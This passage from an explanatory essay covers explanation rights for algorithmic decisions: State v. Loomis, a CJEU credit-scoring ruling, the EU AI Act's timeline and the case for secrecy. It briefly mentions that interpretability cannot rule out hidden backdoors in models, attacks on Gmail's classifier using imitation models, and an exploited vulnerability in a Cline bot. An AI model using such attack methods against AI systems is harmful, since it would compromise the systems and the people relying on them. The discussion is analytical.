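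These methods are good at confirming a mechanism that researchers already suspect, but they can't show that a production model contains no other mechanism, such as a hidden bias or a backdoor. If they could, METR's reviewers would not have had to base their judgment in October on what the models were incapable of doing. For an institution that scores people on 15 facts, it is easier to use a model whose workings people can follow, as Amsterdam did.

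### Two people who asked for an explanation

Courts in Wisconsin and Luxembourg have ruled very differently on what a person affected by a decision can make the other side reveal.

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. In 2013, a judge who had seen his high-risk score from COMPAS sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because the maker of COMPAS treated the weights behind the score as a trade secret.

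In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court disagreed. It reasoned that Loomis could check the questionnaire answers and criminal records used for the score, and that the judge had said the sentence would have been the same without it. But the court required each score to come with a written warning to judges that, among other things, the maker won't reveal how the program weighs its inputs and studies have questioned the program's treatment of minority offenders.

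Checking the inputs is useful because a conviction listed in error could make a score wrong. But a person with an accurate record can still get a wrong score if a factor is badly weighted, and neither Loomis nor the judge could examine the weights. The warning informs the judge of this opacity but does not reduce it.

The European case began when an Austrian phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*. The customer asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result, and an Austrian court found that the company had broken data protection law by failing to give "meaningful information about the logic involved".

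The EU's Court of Justice then ruled on what such information must contain. According to the court's press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. A company has to describe the procedure it actually applied, so that people can tell which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm or a detailed account of every step would not be enough because, as Mondaq explains, neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible.

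One acceptable approach is to tell people how different data would have changed the result. A lender might say that an applicant would have passed if they had moved house once in two years instead of three times. The company can do this without revealing how the model works. But a complex model may allow hundreds of such explanations, and the company can pick the one that sounds most reasonable. Somebody with access to the system needs to be able to check that the explanation is true.

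The court provided for that, at least where trade secrets are in dispute. A company that considers part of the information secret must show it to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. Lawyers Week reports that national law may not automatically deny access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. This review is probably the best answer so far to the problem in *Loomis*, though Mondaq expects it to burden regulators, who would need to understand the systems they are shown.

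The European customer who was refused a cheap phone contract got a stronger right to an explanation than Loomis, who faced six years in prison. The cases are not fully comparable, because the customer relied on a law about automated decisions, whereas a human judge sentenced Loomis. The Court of Justice had narrowed that difference in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. But Europe has separate rules for criminal justice, so a defendant there in Loomis's position could not have used the customer's argument directly.

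The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation, even for decisions that are not fully automated. It covers decisions based on output from high-risk systems in areas such as credit, hiring, benefits and policing, when the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The organisation may know little about a model it bought, so the value of this right depends partly on what the vendor tells it.

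The right to an explanation will probably have little practical force before December 2027, because it applies only to high-risk systems and the Act's duties for those systems have been postponed. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in July moved the duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as those above, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

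### When secrecy is justified

Companies have an interest in protecting trade secrets, since a competitor could copy a training method as soon as it was published. METR (2025), which had seen both the redacted and unredacted versions of an earlier Anthropic report, found the company's redactions justified on balance. IBM's score of 95 suggests that a developer can disclose a great deal and stay in business, but IBM isn't competing to build the most capable model and may have less to lose. Commercial secrecy is therefore a fair reason to keep training methods from the public, but a weak reason to keep them from a regulator bound to confidentiality.

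The argument that disclosure encourages gaming depends on what people would do with the information. If an insurer reveals that it charges less for gentle braking, drivers may brake more gently, which benefits everyone. If a benefits agency reveals that it never checks claims below €400, it will get many claims just under that amount. Explaining individual decisions carries a risk between these two, because one refusal letter reveals little about the rule, but a thousand applicants could work out most of it by comparing their letters.

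Secrecy also gives some protection against attackers. Keeping the retrained weights of Gmail's file classifier private made one attack much less successful, although attackers could undo much of the benefit by using imitation models. Keeping a known flaw secret is riskier. Cline did not act on Khan's private report for more than a month, and removed the vulnerable bot only after Khan published the details. By then, according to Khan, someone had found the attack on Khan's public test copy of the project and used it against Cline.

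All three arguments concern how a system works, and they hardly apply to how often it goes wrong or for whom. A fraudster can't exploit the false positive rate for single mothers, and a competitor can't build a product from it. Britain's police threshold is particularly odd to keep secret, since knowing it would help a defence lawyer a great deal and be of little use to a suspect on the run.
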